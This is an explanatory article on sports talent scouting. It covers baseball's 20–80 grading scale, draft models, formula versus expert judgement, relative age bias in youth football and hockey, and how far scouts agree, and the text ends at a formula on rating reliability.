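# What sports talent scouting shows about model-assisted selection and human override

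## How do clubs choose players, and what counts as overriding a model?

Talent scouting is how sports clubs find young players, judge how good they will become and decide which to take on. For most of the history of professional sport, clubs left that judgement to scouts, who watch players and rate them. Over the past 25 years, many clubs have added models, which are fixed statistical rules that turn recorded data about a player into a prediction or a place in a ranking. Scouts' ratings often conflict with the models' results, and someone at the club then has to choose between them. Players' careers are public, so anyone can check years later how the choice turned out.

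Most of the evidence comes from two settings. The first is the youth academy, common in European football. A club takes in children, in England from about the age of eight, coaches them for years and releases most of them before they are adults. *Challenges and solutions to talent (de)selection and development* (Barraclough, Till and colleagues, 2025) describes selection and release in these academies as a single continuing process, with staff frequently deciding who moves up to the next squad and who leaves. Coaches may rate a boy's performance every week and his potential every six weeks or every quarter. English academy rules also require physical tests. A club can release a boy a year later if it kept him by mistake, but it seldom gets the chance to correct a mistaken release.

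The second setting is the draft, the yearly event in which the clubs of a North American league take turns choosing new players. Clubs with poor records generally choose early, though some leagues decide the first picks by lottery. In baseball, each club chooses about 20 players from high schools, junior colleges and universities. A draft is easy to compare with a ranking because it puts players in order, from the first pick to the last.

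### What scouts record and what models use

A scout goes to games, times runners, watches how a pitcher's arm moves, asks around about the player's character, and then writes a report that combines prose and numbers. If the club is seriously interested, it sends a second scout, called a cross-checker. How far the two agree is a measure of reliability, but as the analysis site Baseball Prospectus points out, scouts who agree can both be wrong.

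Baseball scouts grade players on a scale from 20 to 80, which baseball tradition credits to the executive Branch Rickey. Kiley McDaniel, who has worked for several clubs as a scout and executive, explains the scale in FanGraphs' *Scouting Explained*. A 50 is the major-league average, and every ten points is one standard deviation. Position players get a grade for each of five "tools": hitting, power, running, fielding and throwing. Pitchers get a grade for each type of pitch and for command, the ability to put the ball where they want it. Scouts grade each tool twice, once for its current level and once for the level they expect it to reach, so a high school player's hitting might be graded 20/50.

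Scouts base some of these grades on stopwatch or radar gun readings and judge others by eye. The scout then gives an overall grade, his estimate of the player's worth after allowing for risk and for how much the player still has to develop. It need not equal the average of the tool grades. The table shows some of McDaniel's conversions. Pitchers throw faster now than when he drew them up. The last column is in wins above replacement, an estimate of how many more games a club wins in a season with this player than with a readily available substitute.

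| Grade | Fastball (mph) | Position player, overall | Wins above replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 97 | best one or two at his position | 7.0 |
| 70 | 95 | top five | 5.0 |
| 60 | 93 | well above average | 3.0 |
| 50 | 90–91 | average regular | 2.0 |
| 40 | 88 | bench player | 1.0 |

Going from 50 to 60 is worth one win a season, and going from 70 to 80 is worth two, so equal steps on the scale are not equal in value. Baseball Prospectus argues more generally that the grades only give an order, so nobody should average them or use them in an ordinary correlation. McDaniel's reading of the grades in standard deviations would allow more arithmetic, at least for tools that roughly follow a bell curve. Scouts' habits complicate the matter further. *Give baseball scouts a (perfect) 80 for tradition* (Kepner, 2017) reports that Dayton Moore, then general manager of the Kansas City Royals,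 said he had never given a player an 80 and was usually "a 40 through 60 guy". Some clubs therefore rescale each scout's grades before using them, according to club analysts interviewed by the sports and culture site The Ringer (2019).

Models start with a player's past performance. College statistics need correcting first, and *How advanced metrics influence the Draft* (2016), an article on the league's own site, explains the two main corrections, which are for the ballpark and the strength of the opponents. Ryan Zimmerman's home field suppressed home runs, and he hit seven in his whole college career, then 11 in his first 63 professional games. Kyle Lewis batted .395 in 2016 for Mercer, a university in one of the weaker conferences, so analysts had to discount that figure but not ignore it. Models commonly account for age too, since a 19-year-old who performs as well as a 22-year-old has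 more time left to improve. They also include height, weight and athletic test results when clubs have them.

Clubs have far more data on prospects than they used to. Ball (2026), who has worked in a baseball front office, writes in *Are MLB Teams Getting Better at Drafting?* that nearly every club now has a draft model, with data on bat speed, pitch quality and athletic testing for nearly every prospect. But he says clubs know little more about health, physical development and psychology than they did in 1990.

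Most people know this change through Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003), which follows Billy Beane, general manager of the Oakland Athletics, through the 2002 season. Oakland won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, with about a third of their payroll. Beane and his assistant Paul DePodesta had worked out that other clubs paid too little for hitters who reached base often, including by drawing walks. In that year's draft they set aside their scouts' preference for athletic teenagers and chose college players with good statistics. One was Jeremy Brown, a catcher whom scouts thought too heavy, who played five major-league games. Another, Nick Swisher, whom the scouts also liked, had a long career. Critics have since noted that the team owed much to three excellent starting pitchers who get little space in the book. Lewis suggested in a postscript that every enlightened general manager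 would end up firing a lot of scouts, but The Ringer found that the average club had 32 per cent more scouts in 2019 than ten years before. The Houston Astros were the main exception, going from 52 scouts to 18 in three years.

### Predictors, outcome and rule

Any selection, in an academy or a draft, has three parts. The predictors are the facts about the player at the time of choosing, such as a sprint time, a batting record or a scout's grade. Most are proxies, measurable things that stand in for a quality the club wants and cannot measure. The outcome measure is the later result by which the club scores its prediction, perhaps reaching the first team, perhaps wins over a career. The correlation between a rating now and that later result is the rating's predictive validity. Between predictors and outcome stands a rule that combines the predictors into one ranking. In the simplest model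 the rule is a weighted sum:

predicted value = (weight 1 × predictor 1) + (weight 2 × predictor 2) + …

People argue about the predictors and the rule but often don't examine the outcome measure. Suppose player A has a 50 per cent chance of a career worth 6 wins, player B has a 10 per cent chance of one worth 25, and both are otherwise worth nothing. A's expected value is 3 wins and B's is 2.5, so a model that maximises expected value ranks A first, while a model designed to find stars ranks B first on the same information. According to Ball, most clubs' models maximise expected value. He thinks stars are what matter, but allows that the two approaches might rank players similarly.

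The rule for combining information about candidates can be mechanical or holistic. In mechanical combination, a fixed formula combines the information in the same way for every candidate. In holistic combination, a person or group weighs the information and reaches an overall judgement. The two differ in how they combine information, not in where it comes from, so a formula can include a scout's grade, and a coach can study statistics and then decide by instinct.

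Researchers have compared expert judgment with statistical formulas for almost a century, mostly outside sport. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 parolees in Illinois and counted how many of 21 background factors were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question famous with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 such studies. He also held that, for a fair comparison, both sides should have the same data and the formula should not benefit from chance patterns in the sample used to build it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) restate these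 rules in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*.

Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies comparing formulas with human judges. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the judge in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. The formula seldom did worse, although the judges had more information in most of the studies. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) found that mechanical combination predicted job performance with a correlation of .44, against .28 for holistic combination. These correlations correspond to about 19 and 8 per cent of the variation in performance between workers. The analysis covered only 25 samples from 17 studies, and in one group of 38 students the faculty's ratings beat the formula by .74 to .54.

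Much of the error in expert judgment comes from inconsistency. A judge gives a good interview a lot of weight for one candidate and little for the next, usually without a sound reason. A formula weighs the predictors the same way for every candidate, so even a crude one does well. Adding up the predictors with equal weights is enough to beat expert intuition, according to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979). *Selection procedures in sports* (2018) applies this argument to athletes and recommends more fixed rules, but it relies on this general literature, in which the people assessed were mostly patients, students, prisoners and employees.

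### Four jobs for a person

A club that adopts a formula still needs people, and they can stand in four quite different relations to it.

Scouts can supply a model with ratings. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Hodgkin's disease, then usually fatal, in which pathologists scored biopsy slides on nine features and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine scores was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had noticed features that helped predict survival but combined them poorly in their overall ratings. A scout whose grades go into a draft model is in the same position, though evidence from sport is needed to show how much his grades add to the statistics.

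A person can also veto a player. For example, the club doctor may read a scan and strike a name off the model's ranking, which moves everyone below up one place. Or the person can replace the model's choice, as when the general manager passes over the top name and takes a player he prefers. After a veto, the club still uses the ranking to decide who comes next, whereas in a replacement a person decides both whom to reject and whom to pick.

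The last job is to set the goal. Keith Law, who worked for the Toronto Blue Jays in the early 2000s, told The Ringer that the club used to average the five tools to get a player's overall grade, even though its general manager did not care whether his players could run. Removing speed from that average would have been a decision about the club's goal, made before it considered any particular player.

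An override is a decision that departs from the ranking, so vetoes and replacements count and the other two jobs do not. A club that cuts the weight on speed in May and follows its new ranking in June has not overridden it, but a club that keeps the weight and skips the fast player on the day has. The usual defence of an override is private information, a relevant fact that the decision-maker knows but the ranking leaves out, such as an injury last week. Without such a fact, overrides have a discouraging record. Dawes and colleagues report an experiment in which people picked the winners of a baseball award after learning a simple rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. Always following the rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew more about baseball and people who knew less both averaged fewer, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used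 the rule less often. This was a small test of one rule, and Dawes and colleagues regretted how few settings anyone had studied.

### Scoring an override

Suppose a club's ranking has A first and B second among the players still available, but the club takes B and another club takes A. Eight years later, B has been worth 10 wins. The override lost the club 5 wins if A has been worth 15, but gained it 6 if A has been worth 4, so B's success alone doesn't show that the override helped. Likewise, if both players fail, the override did no harm, however bad the pick looks.

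An override has to be compared with the player the club would have taken at that turn by following its ranking, not with the best player it missed. Every club misses stars, and its ranking had missed most of them too. Even the right comparison is imperfect. The player ranked first may still be available at the club's next turn, in which case the club gets both players and the override may have made almost no difference. If he goes elsewhere, he develops under another club's coaches, and might have done better or worse with this one. The problem is worse in an academy, because a boy the club releases may leave the game altogether, leaving no career to compare.

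One pair of players proves little, because a torn ligament or luck can make a sensible override fail or a foolish one succeed. Judging overrides fairly requires many pairs.

Sport can provide large samples with known outcomes, at least when researchers pool the clubs. Ball's analysis covered 43,462 baseball picks from 1990 to 2019, each with a public record of whether the player reached the major leagues and what he was worth in his first six years there. The stakes are high enough that clubs try hard, but with the top 100 picks they captured only about half the value they could have had. Over those three decades they got better at ranking players in the middle rounds, but not in the first round. Ball grants that better coaching, rather than better selection, may explain part of the gain.

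A single club learns far more slowly. Twenty picks a year is a small sample when most of the players have little success, and the results take years to arrive. McDaniel told The Ringer that a club needs at least four or five years to grade a scout's reports on young players, by which time the scout has either been promoted or lost his job.

Clubs also keep their models and reports private. This is the biggest difficulty in studying overrides, because outsiders cannot see the ranking a club departed from. Researchers use a substitute, usually a consensus board, which is a public ranking that averages many analysts' rankings of the draft prospects. A club that takes a player 30 places above his position on such a board has disagreed with the public analysts, but it may have followed its own model exactly.

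## What do youth selectors measure when they look for talent?

Coaches and scouts want to know how good a child will be as an adult, but they can only see how good the child is now, so they use present performance as their main proxy for potential. *Relative age effects in European soccer* (Morganti, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which coaches' ratings of young players' potential closely followed their current standard of play. Relying on this proxy does harm because the best ten-year-olds mostly don't become the best adults. One reason they don't is that a child's performance depends on his exact age.

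Youth sport sorts children into year groups by date of birth. Canadian ice hockey, like Scottish and Dutch football, starts each year group on 1 January, so a boy born on 2 January plays alongside a boy born on 30 December who is almost twelve months younger. When the younger boy is ten, that gap is about a tenth of his life. The older boy will usually be taller, stronger and faster, and he has often played for longer. A coach who picks the better player will often pick the older one and mistake the effects of his extra months for talent. The chosen boy then gets better coaching and stronger opponents, so his lead can last after the age difference stops mattering.

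The relative age effect is the over-representation of players born early in the selection year. *40 Years of Relative Age Effects in Sport* (Kelly, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1984 article by Simon Grondin and two colleagues, who found it in North American ice hockey but not in volleyball. Studies usually divide the selection year into quarters, starting at the cut-off date, and count the players born in each.

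### How large is the effect?

The usual measure is an odds ratio. If births fall evenly across the year, a squad chosen without regard to age should have as many players born in the first quarter as in the last, which gives an odds ratio of 1. A squad with 40 players born in the first quarter and 10 in the last has an odds ratio of 4.

*Annual age-grouping and athlete development* (Cobley, Baker and colleagues, 2009) was the first meta-analysis of the relative age effect. It pooled 253 samples from 38 studies, covering 14 sports and 16 countries, and found a consistent but small effect overall. The effect was strongest among boys aged 15 to 18 in regional and national teams in very popular sports. For girls and women, the pooled odds ratio across 308 samples from 25 sports is 1.25, with higher values up to the age of 14 and at higher levels of competition. *The Relative Age Effect at different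 age periods in soccer* (2023), a meta-analysis of 563 football samples, also found that the effect is largest in adolescence and grows with the level of play.

These averages include many ordinary teams that take nearly everyone. The effect is several times larger where places are scarce. *The absence of changes in the relative age effect* (Craig, Enright and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of 512 boys at one Scottish professional club's academy between 2005 and 2017, and gives figures for Barcelona's academy. Morganti and colleagues counted 1,565 players at five European under-17 championships and 624 at the senior championship of 2024. The table compares each of the first three birth quarters with the last. The senior figures are simple ratios of the published counts.

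| Group | First v last quarter | Second v last | Third v last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish academy, under-11 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Scottish academy, under-13 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Scottish academy, under-15 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Scottish academy, under-17 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Barcelona academy, range over age groups | 7.5–18.6 | 3.4–9.8 | 1.6–3.7 |
| European under-17 championships | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
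| European senior championship, 2024 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The differences between the Scottish age groups may be due to chance, since each group had only 11 to 21 boys from the last quarter. But the size of the overall difference between the first and last quarters is not unusual. *Soccer Player Characteristics in English Lower-League Development Programmes* (Lovell, Towlson and colleagues, 2015) found that boys from the first quarter were 5.3 times as likely as boys from the last to be registered with the academies of English lower-league clubs.

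At the under-17 championships the ratio was 11.4 for Portugal and 8.5 for Italy, but only 1.6 for Scotland, a skew small enough to be chance. Countries with larger populations and stronger senior teams tended to have more skewed squads, probably because more boys compete for each place. The effect can also be absent. *Relative age effect in sports* (Castro, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of more than 15,000 professional esports players that found no practically meaningful difference between birth months. Esports have no early selection by age group, and a bigger body gives no obvious advantage.

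A national youth coach who has to win this summer may be right to prefer boys with January birthdays. More than half of the under-17 teams with squads least skewed towards older boys finished in the bottom four of 16 at their tournament, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The age skew may not explain this, because strong football countries also have the most skewed squads and might have won anyway. A club academy aims to produce adult players, so the extra months of age are worth little to it.

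### Relative age and biological maturation

Relative age depends only on the calendar. Biological maturation is how far a child's body has progressed towards its adult state, and it varies widely among children born in the same month. Researchers often estimate it as the percentage of predicted adult height that a child has reached, calculated from the child's height and weight and the parents' heights. In *Player-labelling as a solution to overcome maturation selection biases in youth football* (Lüdin, Donath and colleagues, 2022), 24 Swiss boys aged within a year of each other ranged from 77 to 85 per cent.

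The relative age effect is already strong in the youngest academy squads, while the bias toward early-maturing boys appears later, around the growth spurt. In one English academy that Craig and colleagues discuss, the maturity bias appeared from the under-12s and increased with age.

Craig and colleagues found that, after allowing for age group, academy boys born in different quarters did not differ significantly in height, weight, sprint times or an endurance run. The only difference was in jumping, where last-quarter boys were about 1.4 centimetres behind, which the researchers call trivial. If selectors simply preferred older boys because they were bigger, one might expect the first-quarter boys to be bigger and faster than the last-quarter boys. The researchers also describe a study of 426 players at an English club that found few physical differences between quarters. The last-quarter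 boys in that study had reached their growth spurt at a younger age than the others.

This doesn't show that size was irrelevant to selection. If an academy in effect sets a minimum standard of speed and strength, everyone inside will have met it, whatever his birthday, and the late-born boys who meet it will tend to be early maturers. *Selection biases in elite youth handball* (Thieschäfer et al., 2025) found the same pattern at the German handball federation's talent camps, where early maturation compensated for a late birthday. Girls born in the first quarter outnumbered those born in the last by 2.7 to 1 at the selection camp and 3.1 to 1 at the later nomination camp, and the odds for boys at the selection camp were also above three. A child who is late-born and late to mature is therefore the least likely to be picked, and that child's absence is hard to see in a squad list.

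### Why later-born players do better once selected

The skew shrinks at senior level. In the under-17 squads, 45 per cent of players were born in the first quarter of the year and 10 per cent in the last. In the 2024 senior squads, the shares were 32 and 20 per cent. The squads contain different players, and some of the seniors may never have played in an under-17 championship, so studies that follow individuals are better evidence. Morganti and colleagues cite work by Brustio and colleagues on under-17 internationals from England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Fewer than 15 per cent went on to play for the senior team, and those born later in the year were the most likely to do so.

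One explanation is that later-born boys face tougher selection, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 boys born in the first quarter and 1,000 born in the last, and that ability in each group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The academy accepts every boy who performs at 65 or above. Being older adds 5 points to a first-quarter boy's performance, so he needs an ability of only 60, and about 159 such boys get in. A last-quarter boy needs an ability of 65, and about 67 get in. Suppose also that professional football requires an ability of 75, and that the 5-point advantage has vanished by adulthood. About six boys in each group are that good, and all of them are in the academy. So about 4 per cent of the academy's first-quarter boys become professionals, compared with about 9 per cent of its last-quarter boys, even though the two groups developed no differently.

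In the example, the professionals are evenly split between the birth quarters. Real senior squads are still skewed toward early-born players, which suggests that clubs also lose some late-born players who could have become professionals.

The other explanation is tougher development, which researchers call the underdog hypothesis. A boy who spends years playing against older and stronger opponents cannot win by running faster, so he has to develop better technique, decision-making and resilience. Morganti and colleagues cite a study of former Belgian youth internationals in which last-quarter players scored higher on self-confidence, the trait most closely linked to their later careers. But tougher selection would explain this result just as well, since unconfident late-born boys may never have been picked. The evidence on maturation is also a problem for the hypothesis, because if many late-born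 academy boys matured early, they were not physical underdogs for much of their adolescence. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare late-born boys of equal ability who had and had not trained with older boys.

The reversal does not appear everywhere. Of the Scottish academy's 512 boys, 100 received professional contracts. Only 5 per cent of those 100 were from the last birth quarter, compared with 13 per cent of the whole academy. The difference from the academy's overall mix was not statistically significant, but it isn't a reversal. The same club also decides who gets a contract, so contracts may repeat its earlier bias.

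### The ice hockey draft

Unlike academy selection, a draft records how highly clubs rated each player, through the pick at which he was taken. His career then shows how good he became. If clubs judge without bias, players taken at the same pick should do equally well on average, whatever their birthdays.

Deaner, Lowen and Cobley (2013), in *Born at the Wrong Time*, applied this test to the National Hockey League (NHL). Their sample was all 2,736 Canadian-born players, excluding goaltenders, drafted between 1980 and 2006, whose careers they followed to 2012. More than a third were born in the first quarter of the year.

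| Birth quarter | Players drafted | Played 400 or more NHL games | Scored 200 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 985 | 13% | 8% |
| Second | 820 | 18% | 13% |
| Third | 535 | 21% | 15% |
| Fourth | 396 | 25% | 17% |

Clubs drafted fourth-quarter players somewhat earlier than first-quarter players, at pick 99 on average against 119, but not early enough. After the researchers adjusted for pick, position, height and draft year, third- and fourth-quarter players played about 160 more games than first-quarter players. A third-quarter player's career matched that of a first-quarter player drafted 45 picks earlier. The gap was 43 picks for fourth-quarter players and 20 for second-quarter players.

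A preference for players who were ready to contribute at once does not seem to explain why clubs favored those born in January to March. The draft's eligibility year begins in mid-September, so players born in October to December are the oldest in their draft class, and first-quarter players were the least likely to play even one NHL game. Clubs also give more ice time to players they drafted early than to later picks with the same scoring rate, but that should not matter much when comparing players taken at the same pick. Until 2005, young players could choose when to enter the draft, but allowing for their likely choices barely changed the results.

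The bias was about as large among the first 30 picks, which clubs consider most carefully, although the smaller sample makes those estimates less certain. It did not shrink over the 27 years, even though researchers had been writing about relative age in hockey since the mid-1980s and scouts often considered it in their reports. Deaner and colleagues suspect that the bias starts before the draft. Scouts follow players for several years, and a boy who missed the best junior team at 14 because he was small may still have a lower reputation at 18. Deaner and colleagues found no sign of the bias among goaltenders.

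In *Age effects in NHL draftees*, Wang, Csiernik and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to 2024 with 10,485 players of all nationalities. They counted a career as established after five seasons and 268 games. Players born between July and mid-September are among the youngest both in youth hockey and in their draft class. Since 2005 they have made up 16 per cent of picks, although those weeks cover 21 per cent of the year, and they established themselves at 1.6 times the rate of players born in the first quarter of the year. It is less clear whether clubs still draft them too late. Wang and colleagues state in one place that all their models controlled for draft position, and in another that the advantage over the whole period disappeared once they took draft position into account. The evidence that clubs draft these players too late therefore comes mainly from the older data.

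In those data, moving players born in the third and fourth quarters up by about 40 places would have made the ranking more accurate on average, and the only extra information needed was their dates of birth.

### Junior success as a proxy

Selectors also look at what a young athlete has already won. Barth, Güllich and colleagues (2023) pooled evidence from Olympic sports in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance*. Junior performance explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in senior performance, a correlation of about .15. In *Quantifying the Extent to Which Successful Juniors and Successful Seniors*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2023) found that most successful juniors reached a lower level as adults, and most successful adults had competed at a lower level as juniors. The overlap between the two groups was smallest for the youngest age groups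 and the highest standards.

Football's figures look even worse. According to research that Morganti and colleagues cite, 0.6 per cent of the boys chosen at under-12 level for a German national programme became professionals. Very few boys of any kind become professionals, so the selected ones may still have done much better than the rest. But the figure does show how seldom a selector who calls a twelve-year-old a future professional will be right.

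The athletes who enter talent programmes youngest do not tend to become the best adults, which suggests that early promise is a poor guide to adult performance. The pooled evidence covers 51 comparisons and 6,233 athletes in club academies and federation squads across nine countries. Among juniors, the better performers had joined a programme about half a standard deviation earlier than the weaker ones. Among seniors, the better performers had joined slightly more than half a standard deviation later. The results were nearly the same for football alone, for individual sports and for team sports.

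The finding undermines early entry as a sign of talent more than it undermines the programmes themselves. Early programmes may do some harm, since they bring heavier training, less time for other sports and sometimes a move away from home. But all of the athletes in the comparison had joined a programme, and no one assigned them to early or late entry, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Early entrants include many children whom selectors chose for an early growth spurt or a January birthday, and those advantages fade. Selectors who choose at 16 also have four more years of evidence than those who choose at 12, so they ought to choose better.

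*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to scientists, musicians and chess players. The review covers more than 34,000 top performers, according to Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* In every field, exceptional young performers and world-class adults were largely different people. According to *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a summary from Güllich's university, the world-class adults also progressed more slowly in their early years than people who ended up just below that level, and had practised a wider range of activities. Because this compares the very best with the nearly best, it gives a scout reason not to treat a quick child's lead in an ordinary under-10 team as settled, but no reason to prefer a slower child.

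### Attempts to correct for age

Knowing about the relative age effect has not eliminated it. The Scottish academy's birth-quarter mix did not change over ten years, and in Europe's top ten football leagues the lead of first-quarter births over last-quarter births widened slightly between 2000 and 2010. Lagestad, Steen and Dalen (2018), in *Inevitable Relative Age Effects in Different Stages of the Selection Process*, studied regional youth teams in Trøndelag, Norway, where at least 40 per cent of the players were supposed to come from the second half of the year. Selectors still favoured early-born boys and girls despite this target. Even a team that met it exactly would have had three early-born players for every two late-born ones.

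The Dutch football association recently asked the public and football professionals for remedies and received almost 200 proposals. Kelly, Johnston and colleagues report that the proposals fell into 13 types, only two of which researchers had tested in football. International experts who rated the proposals tended to think the effective ones would be hard to introduce.

A simple way to reduce age bias in selection is to number players' shirts in order of age. Mann and van Ginneken (2017), in *Age-ordered shirt numbering reduces the selection bias*, showed 25 scouts from the Dutch club PSV Eindhoven videos of two small-sided matches between under-11 boys. After each match, the scouts ranked eight players by potential. The researchers correlated each scout's ranking with the boys' age order. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scout had ranked them exactly from oldest to youngest, and 0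 would mean that the ranking was unrelated to age.

Nine scouts had no information about age, and their average correlation was 0.24. Eight had a list of birth dates, and their average correlation was 0.19, not significantly lower. The other eight had the list and also knew that the shirt numbers ran from the oldest boy to the youngest, and their average correlation was −0.01. The invitation had told all the scouts that the study was about birth dates, and all but three already knew about the relative age effect, so those with the list had the facts and a reason to use them. They seem to have needed the age information in front of them while they watched.

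This was a small experiment at one club, with everyone watching the same video in the same room. It measured whether the rankings followed age, not whether they were right, and nobody can yet say which of these boys became good players. Zero correlation with age may not be the right target either. The boys in one of the matches came from an academy that had already chosen mostly early-born players, so the few later-born boys may have been better than average because they had faced tougher selection. Mann and van Ginneken also point out that the numbering hides the gaps between birthdays. Boys born on 1 January, 2 January and 1 March would wear 1, 2 and 3, as if they were evenly spaced.

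Later tests have been less encouraging. Lüdin and colleagues tested the same idea with maturation instead of age. They randomly chose which of 83 Swiss scouts to tell that the shirt numbers ran from the most mature boy to the least. The 40 uninformed scouts showed no bias, with a correlation of −0.01. The 43 informed scouts averaged −0.16, so they favoured the less mature boys. The labels changed the scouts' rankings even though there was no bias to remove, and could have created a new one. *Age-ordered shirt numbering in youth ice hockey* repeated the original experiment with 27 scouts and an under-13 match. Its preliminary results suggest that the numbers may even have strengthened the preference for older players. *Push and Pull Factors*, a review of such remedies, adds that nobody has tested whether shirt numbers improve selection or development in the long run.

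Another approach is to change how players are grouped. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Helsen, Thomis and colleagues, 2021) used national growth curves to estimate a "developmental" birth date from the height of each of 302 players at two Belgian professional clubs. It then regrouped the players by the midpoint between that date and the real one. Before regrouping, 41 per cent of the players had birth dates in the first quarter of the year and 15 per cent in the last. Regrouping removed this skew. The new system would move 23 per cent of the players up an age category and 21 per cent down. In a second test, on 80 players in the United Kingdom, regrouping also made players within a group more alike on 15 of 20 measures of body size and fitness, by up to 10 per cent.

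But the regrouping took place on paper, with boys the clubs had already selected. It can make future matches fairer for them, but it cannot bring back the late-born boys the clubs had turned away. Grouping by maturity alone, which coaches call bio-banding, helps late maturers but leaves the relative age effect in place, according to Kelly, Johnston and colleagues. An early-maturing December boy would play with bigger boys and a late-maturing January boy with smaller ones, but the cut-off date would remain. England's squash talent programme comes closer to dealing with the cut-off date by having players compete with others of the same age and move up on their own birthdays. Researchers have found no relative age effect there, but they had no comparison group, so the absence may have other causes.

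Sports with a stopwatch can correct the result itself. Officials or researchers use past records to estimate how much each extra month of age is worth, and then take that amount off the younger athlete's time:

adjusted time = recorded time − (gain per month of age × months younger than the oldest in the group)

If each extra month of age takes 0.03 seconds off a girl's 60-metre sprint time, a girl who runs 9.6 seconds and is ten months younger than the oldest in her group gets an adjusted time of 9.3 seconds. A selector who ranks by adjusted times no longer favours girls for being older. Researchers have made such corrections for age in sprinting and for maturation in swimming, and Lüdin and colleagues conclude that these corrections could eliminate both influences.

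The correction removes only the average advantage of age. An early-maturing girl born in December receives the same allowance as a late-maturing girl born the same month, though she doesn't need it. Adjusting for maturation too requires estimating it, and the result depends on the method used. The correction also cannot help children who gave up the sport before anyone timed them.

Team games have no single time to adjust for age, because each player's performance depends on the others, but a club can adjust the scout's grade. It could enter the grade and the birth date into the same formula and let past results determine how much weight to give the birth date. Scouts would then not have to adjust for age in their heads, which the PSV scouts with the list of birth dates failed to do. The formula will adjust for age only if someone includes it, and the Houston Rockets, a basketball club, had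 a model that left it out.

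## How accurate are scouts' own judgements?

A formula can correct a scout's grade for a player's age, but the corrected grade is only as good as the scout's judgement. It takes years to find out whether a scout was right about a twelve-year-old, but one evening is enough to find out whether several scouts agree about the same boy. If they disagree widely, most of them cannot be right.

### Agreement between scouts

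Researchers recruited 16 volunteer scouts from a Dutch professional academy, all men, with an average age of 55 and about six years of scouting experience. The scouts had all taken a three-session course in talent identification, where they practised rating players on film and compared their ratings. They watched an evening friendly between two under-13 teams from a stand, without talking to one another. Each scout rated four randomly chosen boys, who wore random shirt numbers, and together the scouts rated 23 boys.

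The rating sheet had seven entries, such as technique, defensive duels and positioning in attack. The scout marked each entry out of ten twice, once for the boy's current play and once for the level he expected the boy to reach in two years. He then gave an overall mark for current performance and another for potential, and said how confident he was in each mark and how hard it had been to give.

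The researchers measured reliability as the share of all the variation in the marks that came from differences between the boys:

reliability = variation between boys ÷ (variation between boys + variation between scouts + unexplained variation)

Variation between scouts arises when some mark everyone higher than others do. A reliability of 1 would mean any two scouts gave a boy the same mark, and 0 would mean the marks depended only on the scout and on chance.

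Reliability was 0.61 for current performance, which researchers conventionally call moderate, and 0.37 for potential, which they call poor. Both figures are rough because they come from only 62 sets of marks. The plausible range was 0.33 to 0.79 for current performance and 0.05 to 0.62 for potential. The scouts found potential harder to judge, rating the difficulty 3.08 out of 5 against 2.67 for current performance, but they were about equally confident in both, at 3.60 and 3.69 out of 5.

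A scout's overall marks for current performance and potential also had a correlation of 0.81. If the boys' real qualities were the only link between the two marks, the correlation could not exceed about 0.48, the square root of 0.61 × 0.37. The rest probably comes from the scouts, since a scout who overrated a boy's play that evening would tend to overrate his future too. *Experienced academy soccer coaches' perceptions* found a similar correlation, 0.79, between coaches' ratings of skill performance and potential. A mark for potential therefore seems to largely repeat the mark for current play, with more disagreement among scouts.

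Scouts can agree much less than this. *Disagreement between talent scouts* (2023) examined the rankings of the 83 Swiss scouts who had taken part in the experiment with maturity-ordered shirt numbers. Each had watched video of two selection tournaments for under-11 boys and ranked the 12 boys at each in the order he would pick them for a talent programme. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the four groups of scouts scored 0.09, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The scouts ranked the boys instead of giving them marks, so the disagreement cannot come from some scouts marking more generously than others. At this age Swiss football cuts about 15,000 boys to 2,000, its largest cut, so a boy's chances may depend heavily on which scout is at the tournament.

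The Dutch scouts worked for one club, used the same rating sheet and watched live, while the Swiss scouts came from all over the country, had no common sheet and watched on video, though both groups had taken an official course. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, and the two studies measured agreement in different ways.

More time with the athletes may not help much. Roberts, Greenwood and colleagues (2020), in *Pilot Study on the Reliability of the Coach's Eye*, asked nine judo coaches to rate the potential of 24 athletes aged 13 to 15 at seven points during a four-day camp. Only at the end of the second day could all nine coaches rate more than half of the athletes. The researchers sorted each coach's final ratings into a top, middle and bottom group. All nine coaches put the same two athletes in the top group and did not all agree on any other athlete. At least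 five of the nine agreed on 15 athletes, but random sorting would have produced that much agreement on about ten. The athletes had all earned their invitations at the national championships, and candidates are harder to rank when earlier selection has made them alike.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

A rating that depends on who gives it cannot predict well. Suppose each mark is the sum of two parts, what scouts in general would see in the boy and an error peculiar to this scout on this day. The error has nothing to do with the boy's future, so it dilutes whatever the other part can predict:

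predictive validity = validity of an error-free rating × √reliability

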